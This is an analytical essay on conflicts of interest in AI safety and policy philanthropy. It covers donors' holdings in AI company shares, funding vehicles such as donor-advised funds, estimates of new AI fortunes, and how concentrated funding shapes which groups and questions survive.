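# Conflicts of interest when technology wealth funds AI safety and policy work

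## What counts as a conflict of interest when a donor funds policy work?

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. AI policy is the work of writing and debating the rules for those systems. Governments and AI companies do part of both, and nonprofits that depend on donations do much of the rest. Many of their donors made fortunes in technology, some at the companies whose products the nonprofits examine.

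The organisations that inform or press for decisions about AI make up an AI policy ecosystem, with roughly these kinds of member:

- Evaluators test AI models for dangerous abilities, or judge a developer's safety practices.
- Research groups study the risks and possible technical remedies.
- Think tanks turn research into proposals and brief officials.
- Fellowships pay people to train in the field, or to work for a time in government.
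- Advocacy groups campaign for or against particular laws.
- Specialist media report and argue about AI for readers who often work in the other organisations.
- Intermediaries advise donors or distribute their money.

In July 2026 the magazine Asterisk hosted a conversation about new AI fortunes between Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, who runs the intermediary Coefficient Giving. At the end of the published version, *What should we do about all this AI money?*, the editors disclose that Coefficient Giving funds the magazine and say they keep full discretion over what they print. Even if both statements are true, a reader may still want to know whether the arrangement is a conflict of interest.

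### The definition

The standard definition comes from medicine. In *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), the political philosopher Dennis Thompson described conditions in which professional judgement about a primary interest "tends to be unduly influenced by a secondary interest" (quoted in Spevick 2003, *Financial Conflicts of Interest in Biomedical Research*). A committee of the Institute of Medicine, then part of the US National Academies, adopted a close variant in 2009. Under the definition in its report's chapter *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, people have a conflict of interest when their situation puts their judgement or actions on a primary interest at risk of undue influence from a secondary one. Because the definition requires only a risk, nobody has to show that the influence took place.

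The primary interest is the purpose of the professional activity, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. For an evaluator, it is an accurate account of what a model can do and how safe it is. It is harder to state for a think tank, and harder still for an advocacy group, whose job is to argue for one side. An advocacy group presumably owes the public accuracy and candour about its backers, but not neutrality. Thompson (2009), in *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, concedes that people may dispute what an institution's primary interest is.

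Secondary interests include money, promotion, fame and favours to friends. Most are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count and regulate, though the committee says explicitly that money need not be more corrupting than the other interests. There is no numerical threshold for "undue" influence. The committee cites social science research suggesting that even small gifts can sway decisions, and that the recipient may not notice.

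This is why a sincere denial settles little. People with a conflict often reply that they would never let money affect their decisions. Thompson answers that outsiders can rarely establish motives, that a serious attempt to do so would be intrusive, and that decision makers do not fully know their own motives. Another common reply is "judge my work, not my finances". The answer is that many of the people affected cannot judge the work, and those who can may be able to do so only after the damage has happened. I expect this answer to have less force for a test that any laboratory can rerun, and a great deal of force for a forecast of catastrophe, which nobody can check in time.

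Saying that someone has a conflict of interest therefore describes their situation and doesn't accuse them of anything. The committee also rejects the distinction between "actual" and "perceived" conflicts, because nobody assessing a conflict can see the person's motives. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, keeps a version of this distinction. Its *Guidelines for Managing Conflict of Interest in the Public Service* define an "apparent" conflict as one where private interests seem able to influence an official improperly but in fact are not. The two positions are closer than they look, since an official who quietly sold the relevant shares last year has only an apparent conflict under the OECD's definition and none under the committee's.

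AI researchers were slow to adopt the term "conflict of interest." In *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, Hagendorff and Meding (2020) searched more than 10,000 papers from three leading conferences between 2015 and 2019 and found an explicit conflict-of-interest statement in three. Yet roughly 15% to 20% of the papers by purely academic authors mentioned a company in their acknowledgements. Because the search looked for set phrases, it shows that authors did not treat these ties as conflicts, but it is weaker evidence of whether they hid them.

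### People and institutions

A researcher who owns shares in the company whose product they are testing has an individual conflict. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Institutional Conflicts of Interest* (2009), an institutional conflict arises when an organisation's own finances, or those of its senior officials, risk biasing its main decisions. For example, a university may hold equity in a firm whose drug its staff are testing, or a professional society may take a company's grant to write a treatment guideline.

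Institutional conflicts are harder to police from inside. A professor's conflict is usually reviewed by a superior who gains nothing from it, while an institution's conflict is handled by executives whose reputations depend on raising money. The committee found no systematic research on such conflicts, but it did find figures on financial dependence. The American Academy of Family Physicians expected about 42% of its $80 million budget for 2006–2007 to come from the pharmaceutical industry, mostly through advertising in its journal. To refuse all industry money and keep the same services, it would have had to raise each member's annual dues by about $600, to about $1,000. Board members could feel that pressure without owning any drug company shares. A nonprofit that depends on grants can't replace a donor's money by raising dues.

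### Corruption, shared belief and other bias

A conflict of interest can exist without any corruption having occurred. The OECD guidelines state that a conflict of interest "is not ipso facto corruption", and that misconduct or abuse of office is the better name once a private interest has actually compromised an official's duty. Thompson calls that outcome "the victory of the wrong interest". An evaluator who sells a good grade is corrupt, while one whose rent depends on a shareholder of the company being graded has a conflict of interest, even if they grade the company fairly for years.

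Shared belief is the harder case, and it comes up constantly in AI safety, where donors often fund people who already agree with them about the danger. In *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, Bero and Grundy (2016) argue that every researcher has interests such as beliefs, training and expertise, and that calling these conflicts makes the real conflicts look unavoidable. They offer three rules of thumb for identifying a conflict. First, it can be eliminated, at least in theory, by a step such as selling shares, while an investigator's education can't be undone. Second, it biases judgement in a consistent direction. Third, its effects can spread far beyond one person, because a sponsor's money amplifies a single viewpoint across a field.

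Bero and Grundy also show how the looser usage can benefit industry. In a 2005 Scottish tobacco case, the judge held that the company's well-paid experts were less biased than unpaid ones who had given their careers to the subject. An analysis they cite of US drug advisory committees found that each recusal for an "intellectual" conflict led to a decision that favoured industry.

Most people who write about non-financial interests count them as conflicts. *A literature review of non-financial conflicts of interest in healthcare research* (Bauer, Orchard and colleagues, 2025) found that 198 of 206 articles did so. I wouldn't put much weight on the margin, because some 45% of the articles were editorials, letters and other commentary, people who doubt that a category exists seldom write about it, and only six articles discussed actual instances. The review is good evidence of how the profession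 uses the term, but weak evidence that beliefs distort research in the way that money does.

The narrower usage is more practical for donor-funded work, with one addition. If a researcher feared advanced AI before any donor appeared, that belief is not a conflict of interest. Once a donor with the same fear pays the researcher's salary, the researcher also has a financial reason not to change course, and this dependence on the grant may be a conflict. It can also be hard to predict which way a donor's influence will push the work. Someone who owns AI equity, meaning shares in AI companies or wealth derived from them, has a reason to want those companies to prosper, but may also favour strict regulation out of conviction.

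Bias also has many causes that involve neither money nor doctrine, such as rivalry or the wish for a striking result. These can do as much damage as a sponsor, but they call for remedies such as replication or a panel of people who disagree, because selling shares does not address them. Close personal ties are a borderline case. Bero and Grundy count them as conflicts because people predictably help their friends and an institution can reassign the roles involved.

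### How the money travels

Donors in the United States can give through several legal vehicles, and the choice affects how much others can find out about their giving. The section numbers in the table refer to the US tax code.

| Vehicle | What it is | Minimum yearly payout | What the public can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private foundation | A charity, typically with one main donor or family behind it, that mostly makes grants | Generally 5% of assets | Its major donors and its grants |
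| Donor-advised fund | An account at a sponsoring charity; the donor recommends grants | None | The sponsor's combined grants, without the donor behind each |
| Limited liability company (LLC) | A private company through which a donor gives, invests and lobbies | None | Little, unless the owner volunteers it |
| Public charity, 501(c)(3) | The usual form for a research group or think tank | None | Its finances, generally without donors' names |
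| Advocacy nonprofit, 501(c)(4) | A "social welfare" organisation with wide freedom to lobby | None | Its finances, generally without donors' names |

A foundation that distributes less than the required 5% faces a penalty of 30% of the shortfall, and a further 100% if it does not make up the shortfall within 90 days of notice, according to the IRS page *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. However, Flannery and Mittendorf (2025) point out in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?* that a foundation can pay a donor-advised fund and count the payment towards its 5%. Its public return then names the fund's sponsor, not the charity that eventually gets the money.

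Donor-advised funds give the donor an immediate tax deduction with no deadline for passing the money on. Reich calls them "a scandal", while Berger ranks them near the middle of his list of problems with US philanthropy policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) gives an average payout of 23.8% of assets, compared with about 8% for foundations, though it also reports a challenge to how the 23.8% is calculated. Despite this average, almost 40% of accounts pay out nothing in a given year, according to Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*.

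For conflicts of interest, the anonymity that donor-advised funds give donors matters more than the funds' slow payout. Flannery and Mittendorf found that sponsors of these funds support politically engaged charities at nearly 1.7 times the rate of other givers, and that the difference is larger for sponsors that get more of their revenue from private foundations. This is consistent with donors wanting privacy but doesn't prove it, since politically minded donors may like these accounts for other reasons.

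Donors can also use an LLC, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose to do in 2015. The Stanford Social Innovation Review noted at the time that their LLC could make grants, hold investments and engage in political advocacy without a foundation's limits or disclosure duties. But the owners generally get no tax deduction until the company gives to a nonprofit, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy.

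The law also sets rules for recipients. A public charity may lobby only as an insubstantial part of its activities and may not back candidates. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without limit and take some part in elections. Many charities have an affiliated 501(c)(4), often with a shared brand. Charities must still report the names of their large donors to the IRS, according to its *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024). Since 2020 a 501(c)(4) has had to report only the amounts, according to Inside Political Law's *Reporting Donors Names to IRS No Longer Required for Certain Nonprofits* (2020), but it keeps the names in its own records in case the IRS examines it.

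### A worked example

In an invented example, the Alder Foundation, a private foundation, has $2 billion in assets, including $1.6 billion in shares of an AI company called Northgate. Alder gives $3 million a year to a small nonprofit that grades AI companies, including Northgate, on safety. The nonprofit spends $5 million a year. Nobody at Alder has ever mentioned the grades.

There is a conflict here by definition, so the useful question is how bad it is. The National Academies chapter lists six criteria for severity, which reduce to four questions:

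1. What is the primary interest, and how many people rely on it?
2. How large is the secondary interest?
3. How much discretion does the person or organisation have?
4. Who could detect a bent judgement?

The primary interest is an accurate grade. An error does little harm if only a few enthusiasts read the grade, but it could affect millions of people if regulators or insurers rely on it.

The secondary interest has to be worked out separately for Alder and for the grader. For Alder, a bad grade that took 10% off Northgate's share price would cost $160 million, more than fifty times the grant, and would cut its minimum payout from $100 million a year to $92 million. This could weigh on people at Alder even if they aren't greedy, because the loss would fall on the causes the foundation supports. For the grader, the interest is the $3 million grant, which is 60% of its budget, and the committee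 recommends measuring against the budget. The Institute of Medicine describes one medical society that let no single health-care company supply more than 5% of its operating budget, though Alder is not a company, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. A grant that comes up for renewal every year also creates a closer tie than a single gift.

The grader's staff have wide discretion. They choose which practices to score, how to weight them, whether to treat a missed commitment as a lapse or a failure, and when to publish. Publishing a fixed scoring scheme in advance would reduce that discretion.

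Detection is the weakest point because readers see only the final grade, never the draft. Northgate would protest a harsh grade but has no reason to protest a generous one. A rival company might object to a generous grade, as might an outside reviewer who has access to the same documents and isn't also paid by Alder. Alder's public tax return lists the grant, so a journalist could investigate it. If Alder sent the same $3 million through a donor-advised fund, the journalist could trace the money only as far as the fund's sponsor. The grader would be just as dependent on Alder unless it, too, didn't know where the money came from and so had no particular donor to please.

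This conflict is severe on at least two of the four questions, but that alone doesn't mean Alder should stop paying. The committee allows a conflicted relationship to continue when the benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Thompson gives the example of a scientist who holds the patent on a new treatment and whose help designing the trial may be necessary for valid results. If no other donor will pay for Northgate's grade, there may be no grader once Alder stops.

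## Whose money pays for AI safety and policy work?

A real nonprofit in the position of Alder's grader would have few other donors to approach. Coefficient Giving, in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), estimated that philanthropy spent $9–15 billion on limiting climate change in 2023, about 20 times what it spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security, though this range is rough because the multiple is rough. Coefficient was also trying to recruit donors, so it had a reason to stress how small the field is.

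The funders differ in how much they stand to lose if AI companies do badly. A government would lose little of its income. The Facebook fortune that supports much of the field would lose more, and the OpenAI Foundation could lose most of what it owns.

### Governments and established foundations

Governments can pay for this work without relying on any one company's share price. The United States, Britain and several other countries have AI safety institutes. Alexander Berger, interviewed in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), says these institutes have had trouble keeping their staff. He thinks donors should build up the expertise now, and that regulators could later hire the people who have it.

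Public bodies already use tools that donors paid for. Coefficient funded Cybench, a Stanford test of how well models can hack, and LAB-Bench, which testers use to look for biological risks. It counts national institutes' use of both among its successes. Governments leave much of this work to donors, but not for lack of money. Reich pointed out in Asterisk that public treasuries hold vastly more than even the largest forecasts of AI philanthropy.

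Philanthropic donors played a big part in AI before the current boom, giving hundreds of millions of dollars to build research centres, mostly at universities, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Corporate and venture capital now far exceed such gifts, and nonprofits and their backers have moved towards research and safeguards that companies neglect.

### The Facebook fortune

The biggest donors to AI safety are Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. They keep their charitable money in a private foundation, Good Ventures, and get advice on spending it from Coefficient Giving, which they co-founded. Coefficient was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Good Ventures has no staff, and Good Ventures Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation* for the year to June 2023 lists three directors who each work an hour a week. Coefficient's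 grantmakers find and assess the grants, although Good Ventures turns some down.

Published totals for Coefficient's giving vary. Smith puts the total at $7 billion to date, most of it from the couple, and giving for 2026 alone at $2 billion. In November 2025, an Associated Press article from The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), put the total at more than $4 billion. Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point* puts the couple's giving through Good Ventures at more than $5 billion. These figures cover different dates and sets of donors, which explains at least part of the gap.

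The $2 billion is also a poor guide to spending on AI. About half of it is a single allocation to global health charities recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, and Coefficient describes the increase as a one-off. By November 2025, Coefficient had given more than $580 million to AI safety over about a decade, roughly a seventh of its total giving by the Associated Press's figures. One early grant, $30 million in 2017, went to OpenAI, then a little-known nonprofit laboratory.

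A seventh of Coefficient's money goes a long way in a field this small. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that it and Good Ventures are "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy, though it doesn't give a percentage. Dividing its $580 million by the estimate for the field wouldn't produce one, because the first figure covers a decade and the second a single year. The breadth of its grants gives a better sense of its position. It has supported research groups such as Redwood Research and Epoch AI, think tanks such as RAND, a university centre in Washington, and courses that have trained thousands of people. It is also the main funder of the AI news site Transformer, which disclosed this in March 2026 in one of the most detailed accounts of the new AI money, *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*

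Coefficient acknowledges drawbacks to having one dominant donor. It says that some conservative groups that might do useful policy work may not suit Good Ventures, and that it was slow to expand its funding of technical research. Many of its main grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source. For them, a dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about a dollar more.

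Outside donors gave more than $200 million through Coefficient in 2025, according to Stanford PACS. However, the Associated Press reported that most of the money from outside donors had gone to global health, so Coefficient's AI programme probably still depends on one couple. Coefficient also advises more than 20 people who independently give substantial amounts to AI safety.

Facebook's parent company, Meta, now builds AI models, so even this fortune isn't wholly separate from the industry. Moskovitz has a closer tie to Anthropic. He invested in its first funding round, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*.

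The tax filings do not show how many Anthropic shares Good Ventures holds today. They list total assets of $5.86 billion in June 2023 and, in ProPublica's *Good Ventures Foundation*, $7.94 billion in 2024, but both figures predate the reported transfer. If Good Ventures is the charity that received the shares and it has sold none of them, the stake could now be worth $2 billion or more before dilution, or around a fifth of the foundation's assets, because Anthropic's valuation has roughly quadrupled since February 2026. If it sold early, the tie could be negligible. The donors could resolve the uncertainty by disclosing the holding in one sentence each year. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* covers its team members' relationships and investments but not its donors' holdings.

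### Jaan Tallinn and the smaller funders

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, is a smaller donor with a more direct stake in AI. He gives mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. Tallinn has said about half of his philanthropy does not appear on the fund's public list, so his own total may be much higher.

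Tallinn also invested in Anthropic's first round, and he has described his policy, roughly, as investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He offers three reasons for it:

- Prominent AI founders have no trouble raising money, so in most cases the company would have found another investor.
- The amount he can give away rises with his wealth.
- His giving matters more if AI advances quickly, which is also when his shares are likely to do well.

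He concedes that it is fair to criticize him for investing in a technology he fears, and says he is open to improving the policy. He hesitated before investing in Anthropic because he might seem to approve of it. He still doesn't think the world would obviously be better if he had refused, though he acknowledges that investors who shared the founders' concerns may have helped the company recruit.

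The first reason is plausible, given how easily Anthropic later raised billions, but hard to check for a company that was just starting. None of the three reasons removes the conflict of interest. Even if Tallinn was right to buy the shares, he could still have a financial reason to think well of Anthropic. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, declined to invest partly because he expected owning shares to bias what he thought and said about the company.

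Tallinn admits that the policy also has a practical weakness. He can't pay a researcher's salary with shares he can't sell, and if dangerous AI arrives soon, the proceeds may come too late. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 should ease that problem for its early investors.

Other intermediaries include Longview Philanthropy and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which both advise donors and run funds independently of Coefficient. Coefficient says it was glad the latter was funding technical work before Coefficient expanded its own. Transformer also lists the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project as intermediaries. Two intermediaries can disagree about every grant and still be spending money from the same AI company's shares.

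### The collapse of FTX

AI safety groups lost a large source of funding in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and the fraud of its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, came to light. Bankman-Fried was a prominent backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources and has long worried about AI. The FTX Foundation's Future Fund had promised grants to many nonprofits in the movement, and organisations that had planned around the money were left without it. Some grants already paid out became subject to clawback, meaning that recipients had to return money to the bankrupt estate.

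According to Fortune (2025), FTX also invested $500 million in Anthropic, and its estate sold the stake in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. The sale attracted buyers from well outside AI safety. ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat* describes one investor who learned that nearly 30 million of the shares were available and immediately called Darren Walker, then president of the $16 billion Ford Foundation. The call doesn't show that Ford bought any, but it suggests that a foundation with no roots in the AI safety movement could acquire the same conflict of interest through its investment office.

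FTX is an imperfect precedent for the new AI fortunes. Anthropic sells a real product, and Jeff Kaufman, a researcher whom Transformer interviewed, expects that charities would not have to return donations from honestly earned shares even if the whole industry crashed. But a crash would leave charities that were still expecting gifts as exposed as the Future Fund's grantees were.

### Shares in OpenAI and Anthropic

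Much larger sums are now coming from the AI companies themselves. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns 26% of OpenAI and can appoint its board. In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (2026), Olson values this stake at about $130 billion. That figure seems to be out of date, since The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) attributes it to the company's restructuring a year earlier. Investors valued OpenAI at $850 billion by May 2026, which would make the stake worth about $220 billion. The foundation plans to spend at least $1 billion in 2026, and protection against AI's dangers is one of its main areas. It has an unusually clear institutional conflict of interest because it funds this kind of work and also controls a company that the work examines.

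Anthropic's contribution comes in three parts, and they differ in who makes the decisions.

Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026, Transformer estimated their combined pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's $380 billion valuation at the time and a Forbes estimate that each founder owned about 1.8%. If their holdings have not changed, the pledge is now worth around $150 billion. It is still a promise, and the founders can choose when to keep it and which causes to support.

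The company matches employees' donations. It added three dollars for every dollar that early hires gave, and about half of all staff take part in the matching, according to Olson. Many of these gifts go into donor-advised funds, which in effect let the employee choose which charity gets the money and when.

In October 2026 Anthropic also announced a public benefit fund, to which it will commit 5% of its shares. The company will own the fund outright as an LLC, with no minimum payout. Anthropic has promised to report on the fund's activities and not to use the shares for lobbying or political giving. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies nonprofits at Cornell, told the news agency AFP that under this structure "decision-making stays with the company and transparency is voluntary" (The New Indian Express). It isn't clear that the fund will support any outside scrutiny of AI. Anthropic says its safety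 research will continue inside the company, and has mentioned AI's effects on jobs as one issue the fund might address.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. The benefit fund's 5% is worth $75 billion at that valuation. Anthropic says the three commitments total roughly a fifth of its shares, or about $300 billion.

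### How much will the donors give each year?

The best-known estimate predates both the benefit fund and the listing. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, added up three pools of money. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, calls the result "napkin math", and it goes as follows:

1. The OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of a company worth $850 billion, which is about $220 billion.
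2. Anthropic's founders own about 13% of a company then worth $900 billion and have pledged 80% of it, which is about $90 billion.
3. Anthropic's employees have put or will put about $60 billion into donor-advised funds. An earlier estimate of $20–40 billion had assumed a valuation of $350 billion, so simply scaling it up would have given $51–103 billion, and $60 billion is towards the low end.

The total is $370 billion. Ransohoff assumes donors would like to spend 10% of it a year, or $37 billion. That would increase total charitable giving in the United States, which is around $600 billion a year, by about 6%. It would also be about four times what the Gates Foundation spends each year.

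The result depends almost entirely on two inputs, the companies' valuations and the rate of giving:

| Assumption | Assets | Given away each year | Annual giving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuations double and donors hurry | $740 billion | 15% | $111 billion |
| Ransohoff's main estimate | $370 billion | 10% | $37 billion |
| Valuations halve | $185 billion | 10% | $18.5 billion |
| Donors pay out at the foundation minimum | $370 billion | 5% | $18.5 billion |
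| Both of these together | $185 billion | 5% | $9.25 billion |
| Donors give at the usual rate of the wealthy | $370 billion | 1–1.5% | $3.7–5.6 billion |

Ransohoff rounds the top case down to about $100 billion. The bottom row reflects Reich's objection, made to the Asterisk audience, that rich people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, even in earlier periods when new fortunes appeared and public campaigns urged their owners to give. Bradach (2026) reports in *Slow Philanthropy* that American households with at least $500 million have steadily given 1.2% of their assets a year. Reich expects wealth advisers to steer young Anthropic employees toward donor-advised funds, where the money may sit for years.

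This is a serious objection, but the 1–1.5% rate describes what wealthy households give out of everything they own, and it does not fit all of the $370 billion equally well. The OpenAI Foundation's $220 billion already belongs to a charity, and money in a donor-advised fund must eventually go to one. The rate applies most naturally to Anthropic's founders, who account for only a quarter of the total. Berger suspects that the OpenAI Foundation will eventually become a private foundation, in which case the 5% rule would require it to spend about $11 billion a year, twice the top of Reich's range for all three pools combined. For now, though, its planned $1 billion is less than 0.5% of its stake, which is below even the household rate Reich uses.

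Reich also says the estimate could be too low, because many of these donors believe that AI will transform the economy within ten or twenty years, and if they take that belief seriously they should spend before it happens. Berger finds a 10% rate believable for similar reasons, but stresses that nobody can be confident in a forecast that depends on the value of two volatile companies. He runs an organisation that hopes to advise some of these donors, so his optimism about their generosity deserves some caution.

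Ransohoff's asset figure is out of date since the listing. If a fifth of Anthropic is worth $300 billion and OpenAI's valuation has not changed since May, the pools now hold about $520 billion, and 10% of that would be $52 billion a year. The total includes the new benefit fund, which Ransohoff could not have counted.

Even the pessimistic estimate is very large for AI safety and policy. Most of the money will presumably go to other causes, such as medicine and global poverty. But if donors gave away only $3.7 billion a year and a fifth of that went to AI safety, the field would gain $740 million a year, about as much as the high estimate of all its philanthropic funding in 2024. Reich's objection therefore matters a great deal for how much the new fortunes can contribute to philanthropy as a whole, but much less for whether AI equity could become the main source of income for the people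 who scrutinise AI.

Much of that money may also bypass the existing intermediaries. Berger expects the new donors to defer to organisations like his for well under half of it, and told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". Having more decision makers would reduce dependence on one couple's priorities, but it wouldn't reduce dependence on AI companies' shares if those decision makers all hold the same ones.

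### When AI share prices fall

TNW concludes that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". It argues that if those valuations fell, funding for checking AI companies would shrink just as the case for checking them grew stronger.

The strength of this link depends on what else a donor owns. If AI share prices halved and foundations gave away 5% of their assets each year, the annual budget of the OpenAI Foundation, which has $220 billion of OpenAI stock, would fall from $11 billion to $5.5 billion. Under the same assumptions, Good Ventures' budget would fall by about 3% if it had $500 million in Anthropic shares on top of its $7.94 billion, or by about 10% if it had $2 billion in shares. Either loss would be manageable, although a slump that also hit Meta could hurt Good Ventures more. For now, TNW's description fits the expected money better than the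 money that pays most salaries in the field today.

Tallinn's third reason for investing is in effect a reply to TNW. On this view, tying safety funding to AI companies' share prices is a kind of insurance, because if the shares rise as the technology advances, safety work will have the most money when the technology is most dangerous.

Which of them is right depends on why the shares fall. If AI progress stalls, the companies lose value and there may be less to worry about, as Tallinn's argument requires. But share prices can also drop because rivals cut their prices while the models keep improving, because there has been a serious accident, or because a legislature has passed a strict law. In those cases the need for outside testing and advice stays the same or grows while the money for it shrinks. The last two causes are the most troubling for conflicts of interest because the grantees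 may have contributed to them. An evaluator that exposes a dangerous fault, or a think tank that persuades lawmakers to act on it, could reduce the fortune that pays its staff.

Donors can break the link by selling their AI shares for cash or a broad mix of investments, so that a later crash does their funds little harm. An organisation with several years of funding in the bank is safer still. The listing makes such sales easier. But people who believe that AI will transform the world tend to expect its leading companies to become more valuable, so they may be reluctant to sell. When Anthropic let staff sell up to $6 billion of shares in early 2026, Transformer reported that would-be buyers were struggling to find employees willing to sell.

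## How can funding shape an institution without instructions from the donor?

In the invented example of the Alder Foundation, nobody at Alder ever mentioned the safety grades. Real donors may not need to give instructions either. They shape a field by choosing whom to fund, and grantees adjust their plans to what they guess donors want. People also move between funders, grantees and AI companies, and many of them agreed with one another before any money changed hands. Each of these mechanisms can produce a field whose views resemble those of its donors, so it takes some care to tell them apart.

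### Which groups start and survive

A donor who never asks a grantee to change anything can still change the field by renewing some grants and not others. In a hypothetical example, a donor funds 100 policy groups, half of which share its outlook. In each round, it renews the grants of 90% of the groups that share its outlook and 80% of the others, and any group that loses its grant closes.

| Rounds completed | Congenial groups | Other groups | Congenial share |
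|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 53% |
| 3 | 36 | 26 | 59% |
| 5 | 30 | 16 | 64% |
| 10 | 17 | 5 | 76% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of congenial groups to others by 0.9/0.8, or 9/8. After five rounds, opinion in the field has moved 14 percentage points towards the donor's, although nobody has changed their mind.

In the first round the donor turns down five congenial groups and ten others, which could easily be chance. Over five rounds it turns down about 20 of 205 requests from congenial groups and 34 of 168 from the rest, which is much harder to attribute to chance. An outsider would need a list of refusals to make this comparison, and funders seldom publish one. Even the full list would not show why the donor refused, because a donor who cared only about quality would produce the same pattern if the congenial groups did better work. Outside reviewers could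 help by ranking the proposals without seeing who wrote them or what the work was likely to conclude.

The illustration also assumes that a refused group has no other source of funding. In *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* (2026), Jack Lewars, who advises large donors, argues that counting the funders in a field is a poor test of concentration. He asks whether anyone else could become a grantee's majority funder if the main one left, and thinks that for many of Coefficient Giving's grantees, no one could. The advisory firm and small fund he runs could gain if donors spread their money more widely, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly.

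Funders also influence which groups exist. Coefficient's May 2026 hiring notice described "strategy-driven creation of new grantees", according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs* (2026), an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box. This means finding gaps in the field, recruiting founders and helping them start projects. It may be the quickest way to get neglected work done, but the new groups will reflect one funder's idea of what is missing.

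Public accounts are a poor guide to this kind of influence. The same article reports that the revenue of Redwood Research, a technical safety group, fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, while it kept spending $2.9 million a year. The filing doesn't name the donors, and the drop doesn't necessarily mean that one of them withdrew. A nonprofit may book a grant covering several years as revenue in the year the donor promises it, so Redwood may still have been spending its last large grant.

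### Which questions get asked

The best evidence that donors affect which questions an institution studies comes from a donor's withdrawal. In 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a handful of areas, including the welfare of farmed invertebrates and wild animals, that together made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking. *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures ...* reports that the think tank Rethink Priorities had relied on Good Ventures for much of its work over the previous 18 months, including studies of shrimp and farmed insects. Another donor, The Navigation Fund, agreed to sustain the insect work through 2026, but other projects on invertebrates and wild animals had no secure funding. Rethink Priorities also estimated, more speculatively, that it had lost significant funding for research on whether digital systems could be sentient.

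In this case the funding shifted while the researchers stayed interested in the same questions, so shared belief can't explain the change. But the episode doesn't show whether funding influenced their answers, and there is no sign that Good Ventures wanted a different finding about shrimp.

Moskovitz told critics he thought the abandoned work was valuable in expectation, but that unusual causes took up his attention, caused him stress and used up political influence, as well as costing money. He also said he wanted to be able to stand behind whatever he funded, and hoped other donors would take on these causes. Coefficient invited anyone interested in funding research on digital minds to contact it.

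These are good reasons for one donor among many. No donor has a duty to fund everything, and Moskovitz could reasonably leave shrimp welfare to someone who cared more about it. But when one donor supplies most of the money, a line of research can stop because that donor is tired of defending it, even though nobody has judged it unimportant.

A similar argument broke out over conservative groups. An online critic claimed that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, would not fund AI policy work that was even slightly right of centre. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grantmaking on AI policy, replied in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He confirmed that Good Ventures would not fund "some kinds of right-of-center AI policy advocacy", but said the limits were fuzzy and far narrower than the critic claimed. He said Good Ventures did fund work that engaged with Republicans, and Coefficient recommended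 other conservative projects to other donors. In his view, millions of dollars were available, but there were too few promising proposals.

The critic answered that Coefficient had not met most of the people who could do such work, partly because of its own earlier choices. Both could be right, because once people hear that a donor dislikes some kind of project, fewer will propose one, and the donor can then truthfully say that it receives few good proposals.

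### Guessing what the funder wants

Lewars says he has sat in strategy meetings where organisations asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" This is direct testimony that grantees try to anticipate their funder's views, though he doesn't say how often this happened or whether it changed any plans. The question can also be ordinary prudence, since a manager with salaries to pay needs to consider whether the main funder will support a new project.

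For a small organisation, such guesswork is a large part of fundraising. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, which tried to automate safety research, as writing that there was "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". Coefficient declined his request for $1 million, citing his lack of research experience. He thought the field's funding favoured established approaches over the unusual work the field most needed, but he also blamed himself for attempting too much and showing the results to too few people. His account is better evidence of how it feels to depend on one funder than of how that funder's preferences affected his research.

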